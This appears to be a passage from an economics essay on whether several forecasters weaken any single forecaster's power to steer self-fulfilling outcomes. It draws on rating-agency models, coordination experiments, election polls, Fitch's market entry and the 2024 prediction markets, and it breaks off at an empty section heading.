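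The firm's owners keep paying its debts until cash flow falls below some level, and then they default. A low rating raises the interest bill, so the owners default sooner. Default becomes more likely, which makes the low rating accurate. A high rating can also be accurate, because it lowers the interest bill and makes default less likely. When several rating policies are self-consistent, Manso calls the most lenient the "soft" equilibrium and the harshest the "tough" one.

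In one of his numerical examples, bankruptcy destroys 20% of a firm's assets. The expected loss from bankruptcy is worth about 10% of the firm's assets today in the tough equilibrium and close to zero in the soft one, although the ratings are equally accurate in both. Only one rating policy is accurate if interest payments don't depend on ratings. This example has three accurate policies because the firm's cash flow tends to return to a long-run average.

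A lone agency could choose the tough equilibrium without meaning to. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Moody's began testing whether firms could survive if their rating triggers went off. Manso points out that a firm may fail this test and still be safe under a lenient rating that would also be accurate. He suggests that the borrower pay the agency a small fee for as long as the borrower survives. If the fee is small enough, the agency will still put accuracy first, and the fee will affect only its choice among accurate ratings. This removes the agency's discretion, but it relies on the agency caring more about its reputation than about the fees.

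When there are two agencies, Manso assumes that each wants to be more accurate than the other. The result depends on which rating the loan contract uses when they disagree. If it uses the lower one and both agencies start with soft ratings, an agency that switches to the tough policy raises the firm's interest bill. The owners then default sooner, which makes the tough agency more accurate. Each agency therefore has a reason to switch, and only the tough equilibrium can survive. If the contract uses the higher rating, the same reasoning favours soft ratings, and only the soft equilibrium survives.

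Both rules are common. Manso reports that of 50 randomly chosen loan contracts with rating triggers, 22 used the highest rating, 20 the lowest and 8 an average. When interest depends on both ratings, competition between agencies can also lead to immediate default if either agency's tough policy would be enough to cause it. So a second agency may increase defaults and reduce welfare without making any forecast more accurate.

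Manso's results depend on agencies reacting only to the firm's current cash flow. Patient agencies that also remembered each other's past behaviour could sustain any of the equilibria. Bankruptcy costs are the only source of waste in the model. If harsh ratings discouraged owners from making bad investments, the tough equilibrium might sometimes be better.

The same problem can arise in the choice between A and B. Suppose two forecasters publish "90%" and a third publishes "10%". The outcome then depends on how the 80% combine the forecasts.

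| How the 80% decide | Share taking A | Error of the two | Error of the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows one of three equal forecasters | 63% | 27 points | 53 points |
| All follow the majority of forecasters | 90% | 0 points | 80 points |
| All follow the average forecast | 90% | 0 points | 80 points |
| All take A only if every forecaster favours it | 10% | 80 points | 0 points |

Under the last rule, one forecaster can make B win and be the only one who predicted it. The rule might appeal to cautious people, such as depositors who withdraw their money if any forecaster predicts a bank run. Each additional forecaster is then another who could start a run.

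### Overreacting to a public forecast

A forecaster can also have a large influence when there is only one equilibrium. In Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, people want to match some unknown fact, such as the true strength of the economy, while staying close to what others do. Each person has a private estimate x, and everyone sees the same public forecast y. In equilibrium each person's action is

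[αy + β(1 − r)x] / [α + β(1 − r)]

Here α is the precision of the forecast (one divided by the variance of its errors), and β is the precision of each private estimate. The weight that people put on matching others is r, a number between 0 and 1. If the two sources are equally precise and r is zero, people weight them equally. If r is 0.75, they put 80% of the weight on the forecast. A forecaster who shades the forecast by 10 points then moves the average action by 8 points, compared with 5 when r is zero.

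People do this without being gullible. Someone whose private estimate is more optimistic than the forecast knows that others have read the forecast but haven't seen her estimate, so she expects them to be less optimistic than she is. She also expects them to think the same of each other. Each further step of this reasoning brings her closer to the forecast.

The average squared distance between people's actions and the truth is

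[α + β(1 − r)²] / [α + β(1 − r)]²

With β at 1 and r at 0.75, this loss is 1 without a public forecast. A forecast with a precision of 0.125 raises it to 1.33, because people rely too much on the forecast and too little on their better private information. The loss returns to 1 at a precision of 0.5 and falls to 0.68 at a precision of 1.

Svensson (2005), in a reply also called *Social Value of Public Information*, argues that the result favours transparency except in very special circumstances, although many readers took it as an argument against publishing information. Making the forecast slightly more precise does harm only if α is less than (2r − 1)(1 − r)β. This threshold is never more than one eighth of β, so the public forecast must be less than an eighth as precise as a typical person's own estimate for harm to occur. Under Svensson's more conservative benchmark, where the forecast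 is exactly as precise as private information, the loss is lower than with no forecast, whatever the value of r. Morris, Shin and Tong answered in another paper called *Social Value of Public Information*, where they called his comment an important contribution and accepted that it opened a debate about the size of the effect.

Svensson's point seems right for professional forecasters, who usually know more than the average reader. But it only addresses honest errors. People give more weight to a precise forecast than to an imprecise one, so a forecaster who is accurate on most questions has more power to mislead them on the next one.

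Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, extend the analysis to a broader class of economies. They confirm that a motive to act alike makes people more sensitive to public information, which makes the economy more volatile. Morris and Shin examined a two-person version with many signals and correlated errors, and found broadly similar effects.

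Their formula can be adapted to compare one forecaster with two. In the table, every forecast and private estimate has a precision of 1, r is 0.75, and all errors are independent. The last column gives the average squared distance between two people's actions.

| Forecasts | Effect of one forecaster shading by 10 points | Distance from the truth | Distance between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, which everyone reads | 8.0 points | 0.68 | 0.08 |
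| Two, which everyone reads | 4.4 points | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Two, with half the public reading each | 3.1 points | 0.53 | 0.67 |

A second forecaster helps most when everyone reads both forecasts, because it brings new information and nearly halves each forecaster's influence. If the forecasters have separate audiences, each has even less influence, partly because readers know their forecast is less widely shared and give it less weight. These readers also end up closer to the truth than they would with a single forecast, but two people chosen at random are about eight times as far apart, by this measure, as when everyone reads the same forecast.

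Morris and Shin's measure of welfare ignores how far apart people's actions are. They treat matching others as a zero-sum contest, in which one person's gain is another's loss, so society gains nothing from agreement. This may be reasonable for traders trying to outguess each other, but it is wrong for technical standards, where people choose the same standard so that their machines will work together.

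### Trackers, hermits and people who don't believe

The motive to match others may also vary from person to person. Palacio-Vera's model includes trackers, who copy others, and hermits, who do the opposite. After each round, people revise their expectations part of the way towards what happened. A forecast that everyone believes has a lasting effect if all of them are trackers, but if a significant share are hermits, the effect fades and the outcome returns to a level that depends on people's incentives.

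Suppose a forecast raises expectations by 20 points in a society of three-quarters trackers and one-quarter hermits. In a simple linear version of the model, the hermits cancel half of the effect, so the outcome rises by only 10 points. If people correct half of their error each time, expectations are 15 points too high in the next round and about 11 in the one after. With equal numbers of trackers and hermits, the forecast wouldn't move the total at all. No rival forecaster is needed to undo the steering, which is good news.

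However, the effect fades only because responses in the model are linear, with no tipping points, as Palacio-Vera acknowledges. Suppose a quarter of the 80% in the choice between A and B are hermits. A forecast of "70%" brings A's share to 70%, and a forecast of "30%" brings it to 30%. Both forecasts come true, so people have no errors to correct and neither outcome fades. With the hermits, the forecaster can still move A's share by 40 points, down from 80.

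Hermits believe the forecast and react against it, unlike people who ignore it. When there are two forecasters, distrust can let the smaller one change the outcome. Suppose again that a quarter of the 80% take B whatever anyone predicts, and that the rest follow the larger and smaller forecasters in the ratio 60 to 40. If both forecasters favour A, it gets 10% + 60% = 70%. But if the smaller switches to predicting 46% for A, only the larger forecaster's followers and the committed 10% take A, so its share is 10% + 36% = 46%. The smaller forecaster is then exactly right, and the larger has to join it.

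Either forecaster can now make B win, but they have to work together to make A win. If less than one sixth of the 80% distrusted both forecasters, the larger one could still bring about A alone. Public distrust can therefore give a small forecaster the kind of veto that the harsher rating agency has under loan contracts.

### Conditions for each result

These examples and models suggest different conditions for three effects of forecaster plurality:

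- Plurality removes a single forecaster's power to switch the outcome when no forecaster guides enough people to tip it alone, the forecasters are independent, and people don't let one dissenting forecast overrule the rest. The forecasters must also care more about accuracy than about pleasing their readers. Even then, a group of them can switch the outcome by acting together. If people don't care what others do, competition can weaken each forecaster without these conditions on audience size.
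- Power passes to the most followed forecaster when that forecaster can tip the outcome alone and its rivals want to be accurate. It also does so when people can see which forecast most others are following. If people act on the lowest or highest forecast, power passes instead to whichever forecaster is willing to publish it, however small its audience.
- Plurality leads to miscoordination when forecasters value loyal readers more than accuracy and the readers like their side's outcome enough to put up with being in a minority. Audiences of similar size make this more likely, because both forecasters can then stay close to the truth while their readers work towards different outcomes.

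## Laboratory experiments on one signal and several

How much a second forecaster weakens the first's influence depends on how people combine the two forecasts, which the models had to assume. Economists can observe this in the laboratory, usually by replacing the forecast with a signal that everyone knows is meaningless, called a sunspot. The name refers to the nineteenth-century economist William Jevons, who thought that spots on the sun might be related to the business cycle. A sunspot has no bearing on anyone's payoff, so the main reason to follow it is an expectation that others will. Likewise, when a forecast of "10%" or "90%" would come true if published, the main reason to follow the published number is an expectation that others will.

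### A game with 101 right answers

Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer (2017), in *The Power of Sunspots*, put 288 students at the Technical University of Berlin into groups of six. In each of 80 rounds, the computer paired students at random within their group, and each picked a whole number from 0 to 100 without talking to the other. Each then earned

200 − (difference between the two numbers)² / 50

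points. A pair that matched got 200 points each, whichever number they had picked. Students whose numbers were 10 apart got 198, those 50 apart got 150, and those 100 apart got nothing. The experimenters paid a cent per point for ten rounds chosen at random.

Any number works if both students pick it, but 50 is safer. The other student's number can't be more than 50 away, so picking 50 guarantees at least 150 points.

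In most versions of the game, the computer also drew a hidden number, either 0 or 100, and gave the students hints about it. The hidden number did not affect payoffs, and the students had to answer a quiz about this correctly before they could start. In the versions with shared or private hints, a hint was right 75% of the time, except in one version where private hints were right 95% of the time.

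| What each student saw | What the groups settled on | Average distance from 50 | Pairs that matched | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 50 (all 6 groups) | 0.8 | 92% | 199 |
| One shared hint | The hint (all 6) | 46.7 | 83% | 195 |
| One private hint, the same as the partner's 62.5% of the time | 50 (all 6) | 2.5 | 85% | 197 |
| One private hint, the same as the partner's 90.5% of the time | 50 (3), 10 or 90 (2), nothing (1) | 17.3 | 65% | 189 |
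| The hidden number itself, shown to each student with 90% probability | 50 (4), the number (2) | 13.9 | 81% | 191 |
| One shared hint and one private hint | The shared hint (5), 25 or 75 (3), 50 (1), nothing (3) | 31.6 | 55% | 190 |
| Two shared hints | Their average (all 6) | 30.5 | 89% | 195 |

Pairs count as matched if their numbers were at most one apart. A group counts as settled if at least four of its six members played the same strategy, give or take three points, in rounds 70 to 79. One of the three groups on "25 or 75" did not settle until round 76.

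### One shared hint

When everyone saw the same single hint, all six groups ended up following it, and half had settled by round 4. Over the whole experiment, students picked numbers 93 points higher after a hint of 100 than after a hint of 0, which is close to the largest effect possible.

These students had just confirmed in a quiz that the hint was irrelevant to their pay. They still followed it to the two riskiest numbers on the scale, and they did well. In the last 20 rounds they averaged 199.6 points, almost the same as students without hints. This is good evidence for the earlier argument about the sceptic who sees through the forecaster but still takes A. It also suggests that telling the public a forecast was arbitrary would not, by itself, stop people from following it.

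However, participants earned the same amount whichever number they matched on, so nobody had a reason to resist. The result is most relevant to a choice between two standards that people like equally.

### A second opinion that nobody else can see

In another version, each student got a shared hint and a private one. In theory the private hint should make no difference, because a partner can't see it and so can't match it. The only stable outcomes are those where both students ignore it.

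In practice, adding a private hint weakened the shared hint considerably. With the private hint held constant, the shared hint moved choices by 61 points, down from 93. The private hint itself moved them by 9 points, but that was not the main reason for the drop, because students stayed closer to 50 than in the single-hint version even when their two hints agreed. The second source seems to have made it less obvious to students that they should follow the shared hint.

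The twelve groups also behaved differently from one another. Five followed the shared hint, typically after about 22 rounds. One ignored all the hints and settled on 50. Three compromised, picking 25 when the shared hint was 0 and 75 when it was 100. Only 2 of the 72 students picked 25 or 75 in the first round. Fehr and colleagues think that students were protecting themselves against partners they couldn't predict. If the shared hint is 100 and some partners follow it while others play 50, a choice of 75 is never more than 25 away from a partner's choice and guarantees 187.5 points.

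The remaining three groups never settled on anything. In the worst of them, only 10% of pairs matched over the whole experiment, compared with 99% in the best of the twelve groups. A 2012 version of the paper by Fehr and colleagues reports that early behaviour had a lasting effect. Where groups ended up making different choices, their choices in the first and last rounds were correlated.

This experiment gives some support to the claim that extra sources confuse people. Students with both hints averaged 181 points in the first 20 rounds and 195 in the last 20, while those with only a shared hint averaged 190 and then just under 200. Over the whole experiment, students with both hints earned about 58 cents less, on earnings of roughly €19. The difference is small partly because the formula penalizes near misses only lightly and partly because students had 80 attempts. The loss could be larger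 when a society adopts a technical standard, because it gets one attempt and owners of the losing standard can't take the average of the two.

### Two opinions that everyone can see

The private hint resembles advice from a consultant or an AI system that only one person has heard. The version with two shared hints is closer to the case of rival public forecasters, where people can read both forecasts and know that others can too. That version produced very little confusion.

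All six groups settled on the average of the two hints, half of them by round 3. When both hints were 100, students picked numbers near 100. When one was 0 and the other 100, they chose 50, much as if they had seen no hints. Across all pairs, 89% matched, slightly more than with a single shared hint. Changing one hint while the other stayed the same moved choices by about 50 points, roughly half the effect of a single hint. This is close to the effect calculated earlier from Morris and Shin's model.

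This suggests that disagreement in itself does little harm to coordination. Coordination suffered in the mixed version because people had seen different things and couldn't tell what their partners had seen. If the same holds for forecasting, a regulator who wants several forecasters without the confusion should consider whether people see all the forecasts, as well as how many there are.

The game makes this easier than it would often be in life, because it has a midpoint. Students who faced contradictory hints could meet at 50, which was also the safe choice. The 80% who want the majority standard have to choose A or B. If one forecaster said "10%" and another "90%", the average of 50% would leave them undecided and looking for some other cue.

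### Private signals that nearly agree

The other result relevant to forecasting comes from students who had only private hints. In theory, even very similar hints should never steer anyone unless they are identical.

To see why, suppose that everyone follows their own hint, and that partners' hints agree 62.5% of the time. A student whose hint is 100 has a partner who picks 100 with probability 62.5% and 0 otherwise, so her best choice is the average, 62.5. But if everyone works this out and picks 62.5 or 37.5, her best choice drops to about 53. Each further step of reasoning closes three-quarters of the remaining distance to 50, so the hints quickly stop mattering. With hints that agree 90.5% of the time, the best choice goes from 100 to 90.5 and then to about 83. Each step closes only about a fifth of the remaining distance, but the best choice still approaches 50.

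With the weakly related hints, all six groups settled on 50, in line with theory. With the closely related hints, three groups settled on 50, two settled on picking about 10 or 90 according to their private hints, and the sixth did not settle in any of the 80 rounds.

Fehr and colleagues attribute this to how little the students gained from the extra reasoning. If everyone follows weakly related hints, a student who makes the first adjustment raises her expected pay from €1.25 a round to €1.53. With closely related hints, she raises it from €1.81 to €1.83, which may not be worth the effort. So the students were making a mistake, but it cost them very little, and their partners then had to respond to it.

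Because two groups out of six is thin evidence, the experimenters tried another way of making information almost public. The computer showed each student the hidden number itself with 90% probability, and otherwise showed nothing. Again two of the six groups followed the number and four settled on 50. Across both versions, almost public information steered four of twelve groups when it should not have, compared with none of the twelve groups in which students had no hints or only weakly related ones.

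Steering may therefore not require a forecaster monopoly. Suppose that everyone consults a different forecaster, but all the forecasters rely on almost the same data. Each forecaster has a tiny share of the audience, but a change in the shared data can still sway the public. A cap on audience share would not prevent this, because it would treat the forecasters as thousands of separate sources when they are in effect little more than one. The experiment found that 62.5% agreement between forecasts was too little and 90.5% was sometimes enough, but it did not establish how similar the forecasts have to be.

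This kind of steering was also worse for the students than public steering. When hints differed, students who followed them chose numbers that were far apart. In the groups that followed the hidden number, a student who hadn't seen it had little better option than to pick 50 and earn 150 points. One of those groups averaged 164 points, the lowest of all 48 groups in the experiment.

### When a meaningless announcement works

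The hints of 0 and 100 were unusually easy to follow, because they were numbers the students could pick. In *Sunspots in the Laboratory*, Duffy and Fisher (2005) tested vaguer announcements in a market where prices could settle at either of two levels. After a training phase that paired announcements such as "the forecast is high" or "the forecast is low" with high and low prices, the announcements could determine which price prevailed. When other participants saw "sunshine" or "rain", with no training to connect the weather to prices, the announcements had no effect. People could coordinate on a message only if they agreed on how to respond to it.

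The announcements also mattered more when traders knew less about each other. The announcement always affected prices in a call market, which collects everyone's orders and trades them all at one price. It affected prices in only four of nine cases in a double auction, where traders can watch bids and offers come in. Traders who can see what others are willing to pay have less need for a forecast of what those others will do.

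That suggests a remedy that doesn't involve rival forecasters. In the choice between standards A and B, live figures on how many people had already adopted each might reduce the forecaster's power as much as a competitor would. But the figures would also create a new focal point and give early adopters disproportionate influence. In a bank run, live figures on withdrawals would probably make matters worse.

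People may also resist an announcement that would lead them to a bad outcome, although the experimental results are mixed. Fehr and colleagues describe a game by Julie Beugnot and colleagues in which groups of three chose between "work" and "strike" after a random announcement of one or the other. Working together paid more and was safer. Participants did not coordinate on the announcements and increasingly chose to work.

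By contrast, Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna (2019), in *Are Sunspots Learnable?*, found that people would follow a meaningless announcement even when it led to an outcome that paid them less. Their participants ran firms that became more productive when other firms employed more people, so the economy could settle at a high or a low level of employment. Some groups moved between the two levels as the announcements changed, while others appeared to settle at one.

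The difference may lie in how risky the better outcome is. Fehr and colleagues report that in an experimental bank-run game by Jasmina Arifovic and Janet Jiang, announcements affected behaviour only when the best outcome conflicted strongly with the safest choice. Depositors can ignore a gloomy forecast if they trust each other to keep their money in the bank, but ignoring it is too risky for those who are already nervous. If this is right, a forecaster has the most power over a bank when a run would do the most harm.

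### Polls in three-candidate elections

Unlike a sunspot, a poll contains real information about what voters intend, but it can still act as a signal for choosing between outcomes. *Three-way Experimental Election Results* (Rietz, 2008) describes laboratory elections with three candidates, O, G and B, in which the experimenters paid voters according to who won. Most voters preferred both O and G to B but were divided over which of the two they liked best. B had the largest single block of supporters.

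Suppose that 30% of voters like O best, 30% like G best and 40% like B best. If everyone votes for their favourite, B wins, although 60% of voters consider B the worst. This majority can prevent that by uniting behind either O or G, so they face a coordination problem with two good solutions. Rietz explains that their choice depends on which of the two looks strong. If O looks strong and G looks weak, all the majority voters vote for O.

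Pre-election polls helped them to do this, and B won significantly less often when voters saw one. However, the poll often left open which majority candidate should benefit, and the order of the names seems to have decided it. The winner was usually the majority candidate listed first on the poll and the ballot. Whoever set that order may therefore have had the power to steer the outcome, even with an honest poll. When the same voters held a series of elections with polls, O and G often took turns winning, so neither side of the majority lost every time. A society that chooses standards repeatedly might share the benefits in a similar way, but only if the losers of one round can count on there being another.

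Forsythe (1990) and co-authors found that polls "may serve as equilibrium selection signals". They ran elections under the ordinary rule of one vote each, under approval voting, where people can support several candidates, and under the Borda rule, where candidates get points based on voters' rankings. Under the ordinary rule, polls predicted results better and voters were more likely to vote as they had told the poll they would. By the end of a series, most votes fitted a single stable outcome, but that outcome differed between groups. B won occasionally under every rule, with or without polls.

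These polls came from the voters' own answers, so no pollster was choosing between numbers. The majority did better with a common poll than without one, which supports the view that a common forecast can be a public good. The results don't show what would have happened if half the voters had seen one poll and half another.

### Forecasters with followers and aims

The sunspot experiments have the same gap. Students received shared hints, private hints or both, but the experimenters never split a group into two camps and gave each camp a different shared hint. That would be the natural test of whether having several forecasters creates rival coalitions. The confusion among students who received both kinds of hint is weaker evidence, because they were trying to coordinate and nobody gained by failing to.

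Group size could also matter. Each student in a group of six met the same five people repeatedly for about an hour and could learn from them what the group was doing. Members of a large public can't test their expectations this way, so they may depend on a shared forecast more than the students depended on their hints. If so, the laboratory results understate a forecaster's power. But the public can also draw on habits, prices and friends, while the students had almost nothing to go on besides the hints.

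A hint from a computer also has no reputation. Students had no way to drop a source that had let them down or switch to one with a better record, so the experiments can't show whether an early lead would grow into a monopoly. Fehr and colleagues describe an older experiment, by Ramon Marimon and colleagues, which suggests that a track record may give a signal influence. Participants saw a blinking square that changed colour from round to round, while real changes in the market pushed prices up and down in time with it. After 16 to 20 rounds, the researchers stopped the real changes but left the square blinking. In four of the five sessions, participants went on predicting alternating prices. Nobody ran the experiment without the square, so they may simply have been continuing a pattern they had learned.

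Most importantly, the computer drew its hints at random, so it couldn't favour a standard it had invested in, tell loyal readers what they wanted to hear, or undercut a rival. Polls designed to favour one candidate are closer to the work of a forecaster with an aim. In three versions of a laboratory election, such polls raised the favoured candidate's average share of the vote by 16, 8.6 and 6.1 percentage points, and voters showed little sign of learning to discount them with experience.

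## Field evidence from credit ratings and election markets

Unlike the random hints in the laboratory, credit rating agencies have paying customers, rivals and reputations. Their forecasts can also affect the defaults they predict, as in Manso's model. Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), long dominated the business, and economists have studied what happened when a third, Fitch, became a serious competitor. The 2024 US presidential election is another case, with at least nine betting platforms publishing rival odds.

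Most of these studies measure how accurate the forecasters were. Few provide evidence about the forecasters' power to steer outcomes, because that would require knowing what borrowers or voters would have done after a different forecast.

### A third rating agency

Fitch dates from 1913 but remained small until new managers recapitalised it in 1989. It then grew by merging with one agency in 1997 and buying two more in 2000. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its growth varied widely by industry. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share of ratings rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in transport.

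Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used this unevenness to study competition. They calculated Fitch's share in each industry and year from about 1.1 million bond ratings issued between 1995 and 2006, and treated a higher share as stronger competition. They looked at what Moody's and S&P did in the industries where Fitch's share grew.

When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), the incumbents rated firms an average of 0.19 steps higher, as if one firm in five had moved up a step, for example from A− to A. When Becker and Milbourn compared each firm only with itself in other years and allowed for changes in its accounts, the effect fell to about one firm in nine. For individual bonds, it was one in 17. The effect was larger for firms with heavy debts, which have the most to gain from a good rating.

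The ratings also became less informative. Investors normally accept a lower return on a bond with a better rating. In data on about 111,000 trades, this link was a third weaker where Fitch's share was high (the 75th percentile) than where it was low (the 25th). The clearest test is whether firms with poor ratings default more often. Becker and Milbourn compared lower-rated (speculative-grade) firms with investment-grade firms, and firms with two common ratings, B+ and BBB.

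| Fitch's share of ratings | Speculative-grade firms' risk of default within three years, relative to investment-grade firms | B+ firms' risk, relative to BBB firms |
|---|---|---|
| Low (13%) | 7.7 times | 2.4 times |
| Median | 4.7 times | 2.1 times |
| High (31%) | 2.2 times | 1.5 times |

These are large differences, but they are based on only 186 defaults, 40 of them at firms with investment-grade ratings. When Becker and Milbourn allowed for defaults being harder to predict in some years and industries than in others, the effect was smaller and only marginally significant.

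In that model, a switch from a harsh rating policy to a lenient one can raise ratings without making them worse at predicting default. These ratings did get worse at predicting default, so something other than such a switch seems to have happened. Manso also assumed that agencies compete on accuracy, whereas these agencies may have been competing for borrowers' business.

Becker and Milbourn think reputation explains this. An agency spends money on careful ratings now and earns it back later, when clients return because they trust it. A new rival takes some of that future business, so a good reputation is worth less. Many bonds also mature ten or even twenty years after agencies first rate them, so an agency can be careless for a long time before anyone notices.

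### Was it competition?

Fitch didn't choose its industries at random, so some other difference between them could explain the results. Becker and Milbourn found almost no relation between Fitch's share of an industry and that industry's profits, debts or demand for ratings, which suggests that Fitch didn't simply grow fastest in booming industries, where ratings were rising anyway. Nor does it seem to have attracted the safest borrowers, since the bonds it rated tended to have slightly lower ratings from Moody's and S&P than other bonds did. Firms' accounts predicted default about equally well whatever Fitch's share, so it didn't seem to prefer industries where default was hard to predict.

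Becker and Milbourn also used Fitch's 1995 share in each industry to predict how fast it would grow there, assuming it had more room to grow where it started small. The estimated effects on ratings were larger than before, but they varied so much that Becker and Milbourn advise against reading much into their size.

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, used the same measure of competition as Becker and Milbourn, Fitch's market share, but found no relation between it and the level of ratings once they controlled for unobserved differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn had controlled for differences that stay constant over time, but an industry can also change in ways that both attract Fitch and improve its firms' credit.

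The claim that competition inflated ratings is therefore unsettled. Bae and colleagues' result challenges the finding on defaults less, because ratings can become less informative without rising on average. For example, an agency that gave half its clients an undeserved one-notch upgrade and the other half an undeserved one-notch downgrade would make its ratings less accurate without changing their average.

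### Who pays, and who enters

The borrower pays for most ratings. In 2008, S&P charged up to 0.0425% for most transactions, or up to $212,500 on a $500 million bond. Agencies used to charge readers instead. They switched in the early 1970s, around the time cheap photocopying made it easy for subscribers to share ratings. Borrowers want high ratings and investors generally want accurate ones, so the effect of a new competitor may depend on which of them it has to please.

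In *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?*, Xia (2014) compared S&P's ratings of each firm before and after Egan-Jones, a small agency that investors pay, started to cover it. S&P's ratings became more responsive to the firm's credit risk, and changes in them carried more information. Becker and Milbourn found nearly the reverse for Fitch, although both studies concern a new rival to S&P in the same country and the same kind of debt.

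Payment can't be the whole explanation, because a second agency also improved ratings in a market where the rated companies paid the agencies. A.M. Best had been the only important agency for insurers until S&P entered. As Becker and Milbourn note, a 2008 paper by Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips found that ratings then became more informative, at least when judged against one model of what each insurer's rating should have been. The published version, *Information effect of entry into credit ratings market* (2012), explains that S&P set stricter standards than A.M. Best for a similar grade, and that the insurers that sought an S&P rating were better than average for their A.M. Best grade. Strong insurers that shared a grade with weaker ones had good reason to pay for a stricter rating that could distinguish them.

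Fitch couldn't do the same for ordinary companies. Moody's and S&P already rated nearly every corporate bond in the United States, whether or not the borrower wanted them to, and Fitch's ratings were on average 0.2 steps more generous than theirs for the same bonds. Good borrowers can use a stricter newcomer's ratings to stand out, but a more lenient newcomer puts pressure on the other agencies to be lenient too.

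*Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016, finds an exception even to that pattern. Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. DBRS seems to have been fairly lenient, so the incumbents moved away from its standard. The paper also finds that agencies became less inclined to inflate ratings for market share when regulatory pressure increased.

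The number of agencies is a poor guide to accuracy. A second agency improved insurers' ratings, while a third either made companies' ratings worse or made no difference to their level. Who pays probably matters more, but there are only a few cases to compare, and they also differ in the entrant's standards and in how quickly mistakes come to light. Becker and Milbourn cite research that found benefits from competition among stock analysts, but point out that investors pay these analysts indirectly and that their short-term predictions can soon be checked.

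Having investors pay for ratings might also reduce a forecaster's steering power, through limited access rather than competition. An agency that depends on subscriptions has to keep its ratings from spreading too freely, and a forecast that only subscribers see is less useful as a focal point, much like the private hints in the laboratory. Borrower-paid ratings are free for everyone to read, which makes them a better public good and a stronger influence on the outcome.

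### Competition among economic forecasters

Economists in Germany have had a similar argument about forecasts of growth and inflation. Some blamed a lack of competition for forecasts being no more accurate than in the 1970s. *Zu wenig Wettbewerb?* ("Too little competition?") examined several national markets for economic forecasts. Neither more forecasters nor a different mix of commercial and non-profit ones made the forecasts more accurate.

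The study gives reasons why competition may not work for forecasts as it does for ordinary goods. Forecasts resemble public goods, buyers find it hard to judge their quality, and a good record doesn't guarantee that the next forecast will be right. The forecasters may also have been about as accurate as the economy allows already, in which case neither competition nor anything else would have helped much. The study tends to favor this explanation but still proposes ways to increase competition.

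These results are evidence against the idea that competition makes forecasts more accurate, but they don't measure how it affects forecasters' power to steer outcomes. Even if ten institutes were no more accurate than one, the government and employers could have less reason to act on any single forecast, unless all ten published roughly the same number.

### A casting vote for Fitch

Rules that turn ratings into decisions show more of the effect on steering power. Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, maintained an index that separated investment-grade bonds from speculative, or "junk", bonds. This line matters to investors who have to follow ratings. Until July 2005, as Becker and Milbourn describe, Lehman used the lower of the ratings from Moody's and S&P, so a bond counted as junk if either agency rated it below the line. Lehman then added Fitch and used the middle of the three ratings.

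Under the old rule, either incumbent could make a bond count as junk by itself, but under the new one the other two agencies would outvote it. Fitch, which previously had no say in the index, got the deciding vote whenever the other two disagreed. Adding a third forecaster therefore weakened each incumbent's power over borrowers, towards the end of the period in which Becker and Milbourn think the third forecaster was making ratings less accurate. Someone worried about steering might accept less accurate ratings in exchange for that, but an investor who only wants to know which firms will default would not.

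The benefit depended on how Lehman combined the ratings as well as on the third agency. If Lehman had used the lowest of the three ratings, it would have given one more agency the power to lower a bond's rating on its own. The same problem arises in Manso's model when loan contracts use the lower rating.

A rated firm might be able to influence the casting vote. If it had one rating on each side of the line between investment grade and junk, it could pay Fitch for a third and hope for a generous one. Becker and Milbourn found that firms with lower ratings than expected were somewhat more likely to have a Fitch rating. But they also cite a study by Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann that found no sign that Fitch was more generous at that line.

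Borrowers can also gain less directly. If competition makes agencies more eager to please their clients, some of the agencies' steering power passes to those clients, which would fit the larger effect on firms with heavy debts. Nobody in this literature has measured how much power shifted this way. To measure it, researchers would have to find firms whose ratings changed for reasons unrelated to their finances, then compare how the change affected borrowing costs and defaults under different numbers of agencies.

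### Three platforms and their records

Prediction markets produce forecasts that no single forecaster sets. People buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 58 cents suggests a 58% chance. Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain, was the largest market for the 2024 presidential election and let traders stake almost any amount. Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, opened its election market only in October 2024, after winning a court case. PredictIt was much smaller and limited each trader to $850 per contract.

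Clinton and Huang, in *Prediction Markets?*, studied more than 2,500 political markets on PredictIt, Kalshi, Polymarket and the Iowa Electronic Markets during the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign. On the eve of the election, 93% of PredictIt's markets predicted the outcome better than chance. Average accuracy was 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. Three weeks before the vote, Fortune (2024) had quoted an expert who expected Polymarket to be more accurate than PredictIt because Polymarket had more money and fewer restrictions.

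The percentages cover all the active political markets on each platform, not a shared list of questions, so a platform with more close contests would look worse. In DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*, a Kalshi spokesman objected that the right test is calibration, meaning whether events priced at 70% happen 70% of the time, and said Kalshi is almost perfectly accurate by that test. Le (2026) tested calibration in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, using 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, and found that political prices on both were too close to 50%. An event priced at 70 cents was, on average, more than 70% likely to happen. Both platforms had the same bias, so competition between them had not removed it, and neither would averaging their prices.

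The comparison between PredictIt and Polymarket doesn't show that PredictIt's limit on stakes made it more accurate by stopping rich traders from dominating the price, because the platforms differ in too many other ways. On Polymarket, a French trader known as Théo placed $42 million on a Republican victory through four accounts, and at one point held more than 20% of the contracts on Trump winning. He was right about the result, and Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets for the Win* (2024) argues that his bets moved the price towards the truth. It also argues that manipulation was far-fetched, because a trader who pushes a price up has trouble selling without pushing it down again.

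A single trader can dominate a prediction market. If one trader can move the best-known of a society's four markets, counting them as four independent forecasters overstates the plurality. Having several markets does make deliberate steering more expensive, since the trader would have to buy on all of them or hope that prices on the others follow.

### Prices that stayed apart

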